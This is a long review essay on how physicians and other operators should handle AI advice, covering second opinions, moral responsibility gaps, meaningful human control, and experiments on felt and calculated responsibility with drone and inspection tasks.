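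A hospital normally buys one tool, so its physicians never see these disagreements. One patient in five could get a different answer at a nearby hospital that bought the other product. The hospital's purchasing department in effect chooses which answer the physician sees, perhaps based on price, without knowing which patients the choice will affect. Even a single product can give different answers when run repeatedly on the same case, as the radiotherapy software did in the tests by Howard and colleagues.

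Running both tools would at least show which cases they disagree on. It would not catch the errors they share, which may be common if the developers trained both on the same records. The physician would still need a way to settle the disputed cases.

### Asking a second physician

The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed in 2022 that a physician whose AI tool disagrees with her should seek a second opinion from another human physician. She then doesn't have to choose between trusting herself and trusting software she can't question. A colleague can review the case, give reasons and share responsibility for the judgement.

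An obvious objection to consulting a colleague is the extra work. In the example where the physician is right on 80 per cent of scans and the tool on 90 per cent, she would need a colleague for 26 scans in every 100. If the colleague had the deciding vote and were right on 80 per cent of those scans, about 93 of the 100 diagnoses would be correct. That is 13 more than the physician would get right alone, but only three more than she would get right by always following the tool.

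Even the gain of three depends on the colleague doing as well on disputed scans as on ordinary ones. She has to get more than 18 of the 26 right to do better than the tool, and disputed scans are probably harder than average. If she got 16 right, the total would be 88, and the hospital would have paid for 26 consultations and made two more errors than the tool makes alone. Consultation is more worthwhile when the physician and the tool are about equally reliable, or when the colleague has information that the tool lacks.

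The rule may also give a busy physician a reason to talk herself into the tool's answer, because if she disagrees she has to find a colleague, explain the case and wait. That would add to any automation bias she already has. A hospital could reduce this pressure by having her record her own reading before she sees the tool's, so that the software can send disputed scans to a colleague automatically. But nobody would review the two scans on which she and the tool make the same mistake.

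### What second opinions do to reliance on AI

In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Lu, Wang and Yin tested what happens when people see a second opinion next to an AI recommendation. In three online experiments, people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. The AI model was right on 15. The researchers measured over-reliance as how often people followed the AI when it was wrong, and under-reliance as how often they rejected it when it was right.

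The first experiment had 428 participants. Some saw only the AI's answer, and the rest also saw an answer from another person. The second opinions, collected beforehand, came from online workers who agreed with the AI often (77 per cent of the time), about half the time or rarely (30 per cent). All three kinds of second opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. When the second opinion came from workers who often agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.

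The second opinion raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 6.1 points when the AI was right, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. The expected change in accuracy is therefore 0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6.1, a loss of about 1.6 percentage points, though the experiment found no significant difference. If the two effects stayed the same size, a second opinion would improve accuracy only with an AI that was right less than about 66 per cent of the time.

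People followed the AI less when the second opinion contradicted it, whether or not the AI was right. But they followed the AI no more when the second opinion agreed with it than people who saw no second opinion did. They therefore did not treat the second opinion as evidence about the particular review.

Some of the second opinions were also poor. The agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report imply that the workers who rarely agreed with the AI were right on about 42 per cent of the reviews, which is worse than guessing. They contradicted the AI on about 14 of 20 reviews, and the AI was right on ten of those. A participant who knew this could have ignored these workers' opinions, but the researchers didn't tell participants how accurate either source was.

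In the second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI model. This made no detectable difference to how much people relied on the first AI. However, the answers labelled as coming from another AI were the same human judgements as before, so the experiment tested only the effect of the label. People might respond differently to two real models that tend to fail on the same cases.

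The third experiment gave some of its 336 participants a button to request a second opinion, but only about a third of those with the button used it. The most encouraging result came from 31 people who requested opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI. They followed the AI's wrong answers 47 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for similar participants without the button, and their under-reliance did not rise significantly. This is weak evidence that asking helped, because the comparison was exploratory and the group was small and had chosen to ask. Across everyone with the button, under-reliance rose and the fall in over-reliance was not significant.

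Kempt and Nagel's rule would also limit second opinions to certain cases, but it would require one when the physician and the AI disagree instead of letting the physician decide when she needs help. That may be an advantage, because participants in the third experiment were only slightly more likely to ask for a second opinion when the AI was wrong. These experiments did not give the rule a comparable test, because no participant recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's.

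### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

A question about a film review has a right answer, but many conflicts between advisers are about what matters most. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied such conflicts with 121 people and eight everyday dilemmas. In one, a parent is choosing between a promotion and more time for the children.

The researchers first measured each participant's values with a questionnaire and worked out which decision those values favoured. Every participant then saw replies from three AI advisers. For a parent who puts family first, they would be:

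- **Same decision and reasons:** keep the family time, because being present is how you care for your children.
- **Same decision only:** keep the family time, because it leaves you free to take a bigger job later.
- **Same reasons only:** take the promotion, because the extra money will help you care for your children.

Participants most often chose to ask the adviser that shared only their reasons. It got 40 per cent of the choices, about 10 percentage points more than the adviser that shared only their decision and 8 more than the one that shared both. This preference weakened when the researchers asked which adviser, if any, participants would use for new tasks. The share who wanted none of them rose from 12 per cent for consultation to 38 per cent for letting an adviser act on their behalf.

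The study measured which adviser people would like to ask, so it doesn't show that this adviser would have improved their decisions. The "same decision" was the one the questionnaire predicted from participants' values, and some of them may have favoured the other one. But the results suggest that people can welcome advice that contradicts the decision their values seem to favour, if it appeals to something they care about.

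An operator can also use her advisers' reasons to tell whether they disagree about facts or values. If two advisers disagree about whether a parent should take a promotion, but both put her children first, she can ask how much the money would help and how many evenings the new job would take. If one of them puts her career first, she has to decide whether her children or her career matters more.

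Two advisers can agree for different reasons, so their agreement may not last when conditions change. Suppose two tools both recommend plan A to a grid controller, one because it puts the least load on the line and the other because it is cheapest. If the price of power changes overnight, the second tool may switch to plan B. A controller who saw only the matching recommendations would not know that the case for plan A depended partly on the price.

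## Is the person who picks an option morally responsible for the result?

An operator can weigh all the advice carefully and still choose an option that harms someone. Suppose a physician uses a tool that shows her three treatments for a man's cancer. The first offers the longest expected survival, the second the fewest side effects and the third the fewest hospital visits. The screen correctly states that the second has a 2 per cent risk of heart damage. She prescribes it because the man wants to keep working, and it damages his heart. His family later learns of a fourth treatment that was at least as good as the second by all three criteria and safe for the heart. The tool did not show it because the developer had excluded every treatment with fewer than 500 patients in its records.

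The physician's choice and the developer's rule both helped to cause the harm, but that alone does not show that either deserves blame.

### Control and knowledge

Most classical accounts hold a person morally responsible for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) treat these two conditions as together sufficient for responsibility. They add that a lack of control or knowledge excuses a person only if it is not her fault. For example, a surgeon who never read the patient's notes is not excused by not knowing about his allergy.

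The physician controlled what she prescribed. Nobody forced the second treatment on her, and she was free to prescribe a drug that wasn't on the list, but she had no control over what the developer left out.

Whether she knew enough is harder to say. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, quotes Baum and colleagues' argument that a person must be in a position to know her action "under relevant descriptions". The physician knew she was prescribing a drug with a 2 per cent risk to the heart. Under that description, her action was not wrong, since physicians prescribe such drugs every day with their patients' consent. But she also exposed her patient to a risk that a different drug would have avoided. She didn't know that, so her blame depends on whether she should have known.

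In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) use a test under which a person is responsible for the consequences of a voluntary act if a reasonable person could have foreseen them. If the fourth treatment had been in the national guidelines for a year, most cancer specialists would have known about it, so the physician's ignorance would be a poor excuse, but it would be a good excuse if the decisive trial had come out only the week before.

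### Why the choice might make her responsible

The strongest case for holding the physician responsible rests on her role. Developers emphasise that a tool only advises. Smith and colleagues quote an IBM consultant saying that Watson makes recommendations and does not decide what a doctor should do. The physician is in charge because somebody has to gather the advice, judge it and catch its mistakes. If she misses one, she has failed at her job. If a colleague had forgotten to mention the fourth treatment, few people would think that excused her.

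A person who picks an option does not escape responsibility by leaving part of the decision to something else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept that others will hold her accountable. Di Nucci makes a stronger claim, which Danaher (2022) discusses in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. In a version of his argument, hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget keep all the responsibility they would have had if they had allocated it themselves.

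Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Many roads lead to Rome*, interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital, and many said that the final responsibility should stay with them. One complained that "the AI only shows me one road", when the physician might know another road better. We can reasonably expect physicians to consider treatments that they know and the tool doesn't show. But the interviews concerned hypothetical systems, and some physicians gave no reason beyond wanting to stay in control.

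*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues that some AI systems can deserve blame. This is hard to believe of a program that filters and ranks cancer drugs. Even if the program were blameworthy, that would not clear the physician, since both could be at fault.

Smith and colleagues make a more serious objection. A physician can ask a colleague why he left out a treatment, but she often can't question a tool. The company sells the tool as able to find things she can't, then expects her to notice when it is wrong. When her reading of a scan differs from the tool's, she can't tell whether it would be a mistake to overrule the tool or to follow it. If she alone is responsible for every error, Smith and colleagues argue, she would be justified in refusing to use the tool, and patients would lose its benefits.

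This dilemma is less severe in the cancer case. The tool gave no advice about the fourth treatment for her to accept or overrule, and she could have checked a guideline for drugs the tool left out. However, nothing on the screen prompted her to check.

Smith and colleagues also question how free the clinician was to refuse the tool. She will find it hard to refuse if a national body endorses it, the hospital buys it, her insurer expects her to use it and the patient asks for it. The company was under no similar pressure to sell it.

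In earlier work that he and Santoni de Sio summarise, Van den Hoven argues that people should check, before they rely on a system, whether it will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot skips this check and later finds that the system won't let him avoid a collision, he is responsible because of the earlier failure. Since pilots depend on engineers and inspectors for much of the checking, designers have a matching duty to make those checks possible.

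The physician's responsibility depends on whether she could have found out about the 500-patient rule. If the tool's information page explained the rule and she never opened the page, she is partly to blame. If the developer kept the rule secret, she had no way to check the list and no particular reason to depart from it.

### When nobody seems to be to blame

In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for the harm they cause. People normally hold a machine's designer, owner or user responsible for its faults, because those people control how it works. But a machine that changes with experience may behave in ways that none of them could predict or control. If people are responsible only for what they can predict and control, nobody is responsible for that behaviour. According to Danaher, Matthias presented this as a dilemma in which society must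 either accept such harms or do without the machines.

The 500-patient rule doesn't create this kind of gap, because somebody wrote it and could have worked out that it would exclude good new drugs. Suppose instead that the tool had no such rule, but learned from hospital records to leave out the fourth treatment because patients who received it often died, when hospitals had given it mainly to the sickest patients.

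Smith and colleagues describe a real program that made a similar mistake. It predicted the risk of death from pneumonia, and it learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthmatic patients did die less often, but only because hospitals treated them aggressively in intensive care. No hospital used the program, but one that did might have sent these patients home.

The researchers noticed the mistake, which suggests that people can sometimes catch such errors. A developer can predict that a learning system will make some errors, though not every one of them, and Smith and colleagues call the system's outputs "foreseeably unforeseeable". The developer therefore has a duty to look for errors and deserves blame if it doesn't. A gap in responsibility remains only if the developer tested the tool properly, the hospital introduced it with care, the physician checked what she could, and the error still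 got through.

Some philosophers deny that even this is a responsibility gap. According to Danaher, Daniel Tigard argues that if no person is a fitting target of blame, it is a mistake to demand one. Others point out that medicine tolerates known error rates, so a physician who follows a well-tested tool does nothing wrong even when a patient is harmed.

Lang and colleagues reply that this assumes meeting the usual standard of care is morally enough. In their example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to a more accurate AI system, which classifies it as benign. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Lang and colleagues want clinicians, hospitals, programmers and companies to voluntarily share responsibility for such deaths, although none of them is strictly to blame.

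This is a plausible account of what these people owe the family. They can explain what happened, apologise and correct the system even if they did nothing wrong. But a blameless radiologist doesn't become blameworthy by volunteering to take responsibility. Tigard could accept the whole proposal and still say that nobody ever deserved blame.

### Whose judgement does the choice express?

A decision may not fully belong to the person who made it, even if it turns out well. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) argues that the debate has concentrated on blame and neglected whose value judgements a decision reflects. He builds on the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between accountability, which concerns whether it is fair to blame or punish someone, and attributability, which concerns whether an action expresses the person's own values.

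Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter who cares about diversity, team spirit and specialist skills. She uses a program that ranks applicants, but she can't see exactly how it weighs their experience against their other qualities. If she follows the ranking, she hires someone according to priorities she never endorsed. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. The gap could exist even if every fact in the program were correct, so it is more than over-reliance on the program.

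The physician's decision is partly her own in this sense. She put side effects ahead of survival because her patient wanted to keep working, and she could explain that choice. But she never decided that 500 earlier patients were enough evidence and 300 too few, and she might have accepted less evidence for a man with few good alternatives. Zeiser suggests that attributability may come in degrees, which fits this case.

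He considers three remedies. The tool could reveal its value judgements so that the user can endorse them, let her adjust them, or leave them to her and supply only facts. He has doubts about supplying only facts, because somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough, as with the 500-patient rule. Letting the physician lower that threshold would help more, because she would then see the fourth treatment, perhaps with a warning about how few patients had taken it.

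But people routinely rely on other people's hidden value judgements. A physician who follows a guideline rarely knows why its committee required the amount of evidence it did. Zeiser accepts that some of this is unavoidable, but replies that developers of machine-learning systems often make such judgements by intuition rather than by a formal method. That makes these systems different from guidelines only in degree.

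He also holds that even if the physician would have chosen 500 herself, she had to know about the rule to make it hers. This seems too strict as a general requirement, because a hidden judgement matters most when the user might reasonably have made it differently.

Kozlovski points out that when several options are acceptable, the reasons for two of them often make neither better, yet the two are not equally good either. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. The choice between a drug that offers longer survival and one with fewer side effects can be similar. If a tool recommends the second drug "because it has fewer side effects", it gives a reason for the drug but doesn't explain why that reason should outweigh a longer life. A physician who simply accepted the recommendation could not fully justify it to the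 patient.

A tool that shows all three treatments leaves that question to the physician and her patient. Kozlovski discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that a person in this position can commit to an option and so give herself a new reason to choose it. On this view, the patient who commits to his working life makes the choice his own, which a ranking could not do for him. But Kozlovski warns that people who see no best option may be less inclined to contest the tool's suggestion.

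### Sharing responsibility

Smith and colleagues argue that developers also meet the conditions of responsibility. A company freely chooses to sell its tool, and it can foresee that the tool will sometimes be wrong and that physicians will sometimes fail to notice. It cannot make physicians solely responsible by warning them to double-check the output. Smith and colleagues want clinicians, developers and hospitals to share responsibility according to what each contributed, ideally by criteria they agree on before anyone uses the tool.

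In the cancer case, the developer had the most control over the list and could have noted on it that newer drugs were left out. The physician controlled the prescription and was responsible for keeping up with her field. If the hospital allowed her only ten minutes with each patient, it also limited how much she could check.

Smith and colleagues argue that a company can bear responsibility as a group even when it is impossible to find out which of its engineers caused an error. The idea that each party bears a proportional share of the blame is harder to defend. Suppose a physician forgets to mention a treatment she read about that morning. She is just as careless whether or not the system's developer was careless too, so her blame need not shrink because someone else was also at fault. Proportional shares suit compensation better, because the total owed is fixed.

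In practice, blame may fall mainly on whoever was closest to the harm. In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the people who designed and own the system. Smith and colleagues think physicians who use AI tools are in this position.

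One reply is that the hospital usually pays the damages, so the physician doesn't really bear the consequences. Smith and colleagues answer that a lawsuit can still harm her career and personal life. They add that a company that never faces the consequences of its errors has little reason to make its tool safer than its profits require.

Elish's warning is about how people assign blame, so it does not show that the operator is innocent. If the physician ignored a drug that every specialist knew about, she deserves criticism even if the developer unfairly escapes it. But the warning is a good reason to find out about the 500-patient rule before judging her.

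Operators may also feel less responsible than they are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the engineer Mary Cummings among those who argue that dependence on computers can weaken people's sense of responsibility for their decisions. In 2006, Cummings wrote that computer interfaces could act as a "moral buffer" that distances people from the harm they choose. A physician who clicks on a row in a table may think less about what heart damage would mean for her patient than one who has to describe that damage to him. Experiments would be needed to show whether interfaces have this effect.

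The moral buffer and the moral crumple zone can affect the same person at different times. The physician may feel too little responsibility when she chooses and get too much blame after the harm occurs. Feeling less responsible doesn't excuse her, but it may make her less careful.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and governments began to use the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define the phrase and want their definition to apply outside the military too. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They extend this theory from one person's mind to a system of people and machines, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful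 human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. Testing this requires asking what the system would do in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It classified new pictures correctly, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

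The cancer tool has a similar defect. Its lists are good as long as the best treatments are also the most widely used. When a better new drug appears, the list stays the same, because the tool responds to how many earlier patients received a treatment and not only to what would help the current patient.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both requirements. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

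The same thing can happen in the cancer case. The developer knows that the list leaves out new drugs but assumes that physicians will look beyond it, while the physician, who knows that she answers for the treatment, assumes that the list is complete.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say there is arguably a responsibility gap in the weapon case. This is doubtful, because their definition also covers people who are merely in a position to understand. The cancer tool's developer could have asked a few physicians how they used the list. If their answers would have shown that they treated the list as complete, the developer was in a position to understand the danger and deserves blame for not asking. The example better supports their practical advice to train users and arrange responsibilities so that the people who answer for a system also know its limits.

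Even a system that meets both conditions can be used for bad ends. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is therefore clearly to blame.

Kozlovski objects that the framework has no good account of what a system should do when reasons don't settle the choice. Designers could give every reason a numerical weight, but he thinks they would be inventing a unit of measurement that may not exist. He mentions that the system could instead detect such cases and pass them to a person. A tool that stops at a shortlist already does something like this, but it meets the tracking condition only if the shortlist includes the options that matter.

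### Danaher on tragic choices

Danaher argues that a loss of responsibility is sometimes welcome. He has in mind tragic choices, in which moral obligations or values conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. A physician faces such a choice when she has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Even if she chooses as well as anyone could, she will fail to help someone with a claim on her.

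To explain why regret remains, Danaher cites the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thinks that moral conflicts are like conflicts of desire, which don't go away when a person chooses. A man who wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York still wishes for New York after he chooses Aruba. By contrast, if he believes that he married on a Friday and the calendar shows that it was a Saturday, the false belief disappears.

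People facing a tragic choice can deny that it is tragic, make it and live with the regret, or delegate it. Delegating it to another person moves the distress to them, as happens with moderators who review disturbing material for social media companies. Danaher assumes that machines feel no distress, so delegating the choice to a machine can cause less distress, provided that people don't then hold whoever delegated it responsible for the outcome.

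Di Nucci would reply that the person who delegates keeps the responsibility. Danaher answers that delegating can be blameless in itself, as when two farmers who can't agree on how to divide a field ask an arbitrator. He adds that it is often unfair to blame anyone for the outcome of a tragic choice, with or without a machine. This is a good argument against blaming the physician with one ventilator, but it also weakens the case for letting a machine decide. If she doesn't deserve blame, people can stop blaming her without taking the decision away from her. The machine's remaining advantage is that it spares her the distress of choosing.

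A lottery would also spare her that. Danaher accepts that lotteries are suitable when claims seem equally strong, but he thinks machines can do better when there are many unequal claims to weigh, as in dividing a health budget.

Critics object that a machine can make a tragic choice harder to ignore, because its designers have to state exactly how it trades one value against another. Danaher concedes this, but replies that designers can also build a system that hides its trade-offs. That secrecy would be a serious drawback, even if it eased consciences, because the patients who lost out could not learn how the machine had weighed their claims. An organisation could also more easily avoid blame by presenting an ordinary choice as a tragic one. Danaher recognises this danger and wants open discussion before anyone delegates such a choice.

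Danaher's argument does little to excuse anyone in the cancer case. The shortlist of three treatments made a sacrifice seem unavoidable, but the fourth treatment would have spared the patient's heart without giving up anything the second offered. His argument supports tools that make the choice themselves, and a tool that only lists three options leaves the burden of choosing with the physician.

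The person who limits the options may be more responsible than the one who picks from them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an example in which a captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to have all of them shot if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm concludes that responsibility traces back to the captain, who created the dilemma. A developer who excludes a drug out of caution has done nothing comparable to threatening murder but, like the captain, has decided which outcomes are open to someone else. The physician, unlike Jim, also didn't know that anyone had limited her options.

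### Where the positions really differ

Much of the disagreement about the physician disappears once the facts are clear. The table lists a reasonable verdict for each of four versions of the case.

| Why the patient didn't get the fourth treatment | Who is to blame |
|---|---|
| The physician knew about it but forgot to mention it | The physician |
| The guidelines recommended it, but she relied on the list | The physician, and also the developer if it presented the list as complete |
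| The developer hid the fact that the list left out new drugs | The developer |
| A learned error got through careful testing and checking | Nobody |

Even when the guidelines recommended the drug, people can disagree about how much checking to expect from a physician with ten minutes for each patient. That question is partly factual, and a hospital could investigate it by removing a good treatment from some test cases and counting how many of its physicians noticed. If hardly any did, it would be unfair to blame one of them for missing it with a real patient.

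No test of this kind can settle the case of the learned error, because the disagreement there is moral. Lang and colleagues think the people who built and used the tool should take responsibility even though they did nothing wrong, whereas Tigard thinks there is no gap in responsibility to fill. Zeiser's question arises even if the patient recovers fully, since the physician's choice may still have depended on a value judgement she never knew about.

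## How much responsibility do people feel, and how much do others assign them?

The physician who prescribed the drug might feel guilty even if she did nothing wrong, and the patient's family might blame her even if the developer was at fault. Neither reaction shows whether she deserves blame, but both matter in practice. An operator who feels responsible for the outcome may check the tool more carefully, and she could lose her job if other people blame her.

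### Supervising a drone with six, four, two or one option

In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had people supervise a simulated delivery drone and varied how many actions an AI tool let them select. They recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274. Each person watched ten 40-second videos filmed from a drone, with readings such as altitude, battery level and wind speed. About 30 seconds into each flight, a problem occurred, such as the battery running low or a tree coming too close. Ten seconds later, the video disappeared and six actions appeared, including flying higher, flying left and landing immediately. The person had up to seven seconds to choose one or refuse them all.

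One group could select any of the six actions. For the other groups, the tool greyed out actions it supposedly classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In each of the first nine situations, exactly one action would save the drone, and everyone could select it. The two-action and four-action groups were also left with tempting wrong actions, the ones people had chosen most often in an earlier study. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so everyone had at least one crash to judge.

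In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), people rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7 after the crash. People who could select only one action felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups, but there was no significant difference between two, four and six actions. People with one action also saw a weaker link between their own behaviour and the crash, and felt they had understood less about it. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small drop in felt responsibility from six actions to two.

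People who had a choice felt more responsible for the tenth crash than people who had none, even though no choice could have prevented or changed it. Those who chose didn't know this at the time, and some of the actions looked plausible.

The groups' experiences before the tenth situation also differed. People with one action had seen the tool's selection work every time they accepted it, so the crash was its first failure. The 2024 paper estimates that the other groups had got only about 50 to 70 per cent of the later situations right. They had crashed drones through their own mistakes, and some may have been thinking of those crashes when they answered.

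The one-action group was by far the most accurate, but the design guaranteed this, because people in that group could go wrong only by refusing the action or running out of time. A real tool would sometimes leave only a wrong action, and they would have had no way to correct it. Cutting six actions to four or two did not significantly raise average accuracy. In a more detailed analysis, people with six actions were about 15 percentage points less accurate at the start than people with two, but they had caught up by the ninth situation.

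Faas and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2026 paper that ratings of the AI's and the developer's responsibility did not change between the groups, but the tests they report support this only for the developer. Ratings of the AI differed significantly across the four groups (H = 11.35, p < 0.01, on a test that compares ranked answers), and the one-action group differed from the six-action group. The paper does not state which of these two groups held the AI more responsible, so we cannot conclude that people without a choice shifted responsibility to the tool.

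The paper also concludes that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, but the question was too vague to show this. The researchers asked whether "the system was responsible for the crash", and people say that ice was responsible for a crash without blaming the ice. They also asked participants how far they themselves were to blame and should be punished, which would have separated moral from causal responsibility, but neither paper reports the answers.

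### Pseudo-choices and the feeling of autonomy

People offered only one action could refuse it, but then the drone would crash. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice, one that exists on the screen but gives the operator no acceptable alternative. People in all four groups rarely refused every action they were offered. The group figures add up to 50 such refusals in about 2,740 decisions, although the paper's discussion gives 44.

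According to the paper, oversight would also be ineffective if a tool left the operator one suitable and one unsuitable action, and holding the operator morally responsible would then be unreasonable. The two-action group was nearly in this position, since only one of its two actions could save the drone, but the test did not detect that its members felt less responsible than people with six actions. Their feeling is defensible, because the wrong action was tempting and they often chose it, so the outcome did depend on them in the first nine situations. But this result also means that a company might keep its operators feeling responsible simply by showing a bad option beside the good one. Faas and colleagues recognise this danger in the 2024 paper.

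That paper focuses on autonomy, measured by how able people felt to make their own decisions. People with one action felt less autonomous than every other group, and the gap grew. Their estimated average rating fell from 4.3 out of 7 after the first situation to about 3.9 after the tenth, while the rating of people with six actions stayed at about 4.8. People with one action also found the work less meaningful than people with two or six did. The task was less demanding for them than for people with four or six, and they decided faster than everyone else. Motivation did not differ between the groups, though ten short videos may be too few to reduce it.

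Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous were more accurate, by about 5 percentage points for each point on the scale. Autonomy may have helped them perform better, as theories of work design predict. Performing better could also have made them feel more autonomous, because a person who keeps saving the drone has good reason to say that she can prevent crashes independently.

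### A measure of causal responsibility

Ratings show how responsible people felt, but not how much they contributed to the choice. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate that contribution. They ask how well an observer could predict the action if she knew everything the automation had observed, concluded and selected. Any uncertainty that remains must come from the person.

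They measure uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory. If an action X has several possible values x with probabilities p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

For n equally likely actions this is simply log₂ n, in units called bits. It is zero when only one action is possible. If Z is the action that is finally carried out, the person's causal responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation) / H(Z),

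where the numerator is the uncertainty about Z that remains once the observer knows the automation's part. The result lies between 0, when the automation fully determines the action, and 1, when knowing the automation's part doesn't help to predict it.

With a tool that only advises, the action carried out is whatever the operator chooses. If X is her choice and Y is the tool's output, the formula becomes

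Resp(X) = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X),

where H(X, Y) is the uncertainty about the two together. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, print this with H(X) subtracted in the numerator instead of H(Y). This is a misprint, and it can reverse the result. If the tool's output never varies, H(Y) is zero and H(X, Y) equals H(X). The correct formula then gives the operator a responsibility of 1, and the misprinted one gives her 0.

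We can apply the measure to the drone by assuming that, over many situations, each of the six actions is equally likely and the operator chooses evenly among those the tool leaves. An observer who doesn't know what the tool greyed out has log₂ 6 (2.58) bits of uncertainty about the operator's action. Once she knows which k actions are left, she has log₂ k bits. The operator's causal responsibility is therefore log₂ k divided by log₂ 6.

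| Selectable actions | Remaining uncertainty | Causal responsibility | Felt responsibility in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.58 bits | 1.00 | Higher than with one action |
| 4 | 2.00 bits | 0.77 | No detectable difference from six |
| 2 | 1.00 bit | 0.39 | No detectable difference from six |
| 1 | 0 bits | 0 | Lower than in every other group |

The calculated share of responsibility falls each time the tool removes options, and an operator left with two actions has lost about three-fifths of it. Felt responsibility did not detectably fall until the calculated share reached zero. People seem to have responded to whether they had any choice, and much less to how many options the tool had removed.

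This doesn't make the feeling a mistake, because the measure has odd features. It ignores how good the options are, so removing an action that no competent person would take can lower the operator's share as much as removing a serious alternative. It also ignores skill. Someone who clicked at random among six actions and an expert who always found the right one would both score 1.00, because the tool's output doesn't help predict either person's choice. And it measures influence over which action is carried out, not over whether the drone crashes. In the tenth situation, people with six actions had full influence over the action and none over whether the drone crashed.

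Douer and Meyer intend the measure as an average over many future events, for comparing designs before an accident happens. For a single past event, they describe an earlier model in which each person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make that person's action decisive. If a plan needs one officer's approval and two officers give it, neither approval is decisive, but each would have been if the other officer had refused, so N is 1 and each officer scores one-half. In the collision over Überlingen, either crew could have prevented the crash by flying differently, so N is 0 and both crews score 1. Neither model measures fault. An operator whose average share is close to zero may still have approved an action she had good reason to refuse.

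### Comparing calculated, measured and felt responsibility

In their 2019 paper, Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students who played quality inspectors. On each trial, students saw a rectangle on a screen and decided whether it came from a batch of intact or defective items. Defective items were usually longer. A red or green light showed a tool's classification. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

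For half the students, the two batches overlapped so much that a person working alone could be right at most about 69 per cent of the time. For the other half, the maximum was about 87 per cent. Every student worked with two tools, one about 69 per cent accurate and the other about 87 per cent. The researchers calculated how much responsibility a person would have if she combined her own judgement with the tool's output as well as possible, then applied the same formula to what the students did. The students also rated their own contribution and how far another person using the tool would remain responsible.

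| Student | Tool | Calculated | Measured | Own rating (1–7) | Rating of another person (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The calculation came close to the students' actual share of causal responsibility, except when a less accurate student had an accurate tool. These students should have followed the tool's light almost every time, but they overestimated their own ability and kept overruling it. They distinguished intact from defective items less well than the tool did alone. Their share of responsibility was larger because they used the tool badly, so a hospital or grid company should not treat a high responsibility score as a sign of good oversight.

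A second experiment gave 30 less accurate students two tools that were equally good at telling the batches apart. One tool weighed errors the same way as the students' scoring. The other was set to avoid missed defects even if that meant many false alarms. It caught 99.6 per cent of defective items but also flagged 65 per cent of intact ones, so a flagged item had only a 51 per cent chance of being defective. The students had to judge most flagged items for themselves. Between the first tool and the second, their calculated responsibility rose from 12 to 73 per cent, their measured responsibility from 43 to 85 per cent, and their own rating from 2.3 to 4.2. An operator's contribution therefore depends on both the tool's accuracy and whether its designers share her priorities.

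Across the six conditions of the two experiments, the students' average ratings of their own contribution closely matched their actual contribution, with a correlation of 0.94. Because this correlation is based on six group averages, it is weak evidence of how well any one student judged herself. The ratings depended more on how good students thought the tool was than on how much they had contributed. An operator who overestimates her tool may therefore underestimate her own part in its errors.

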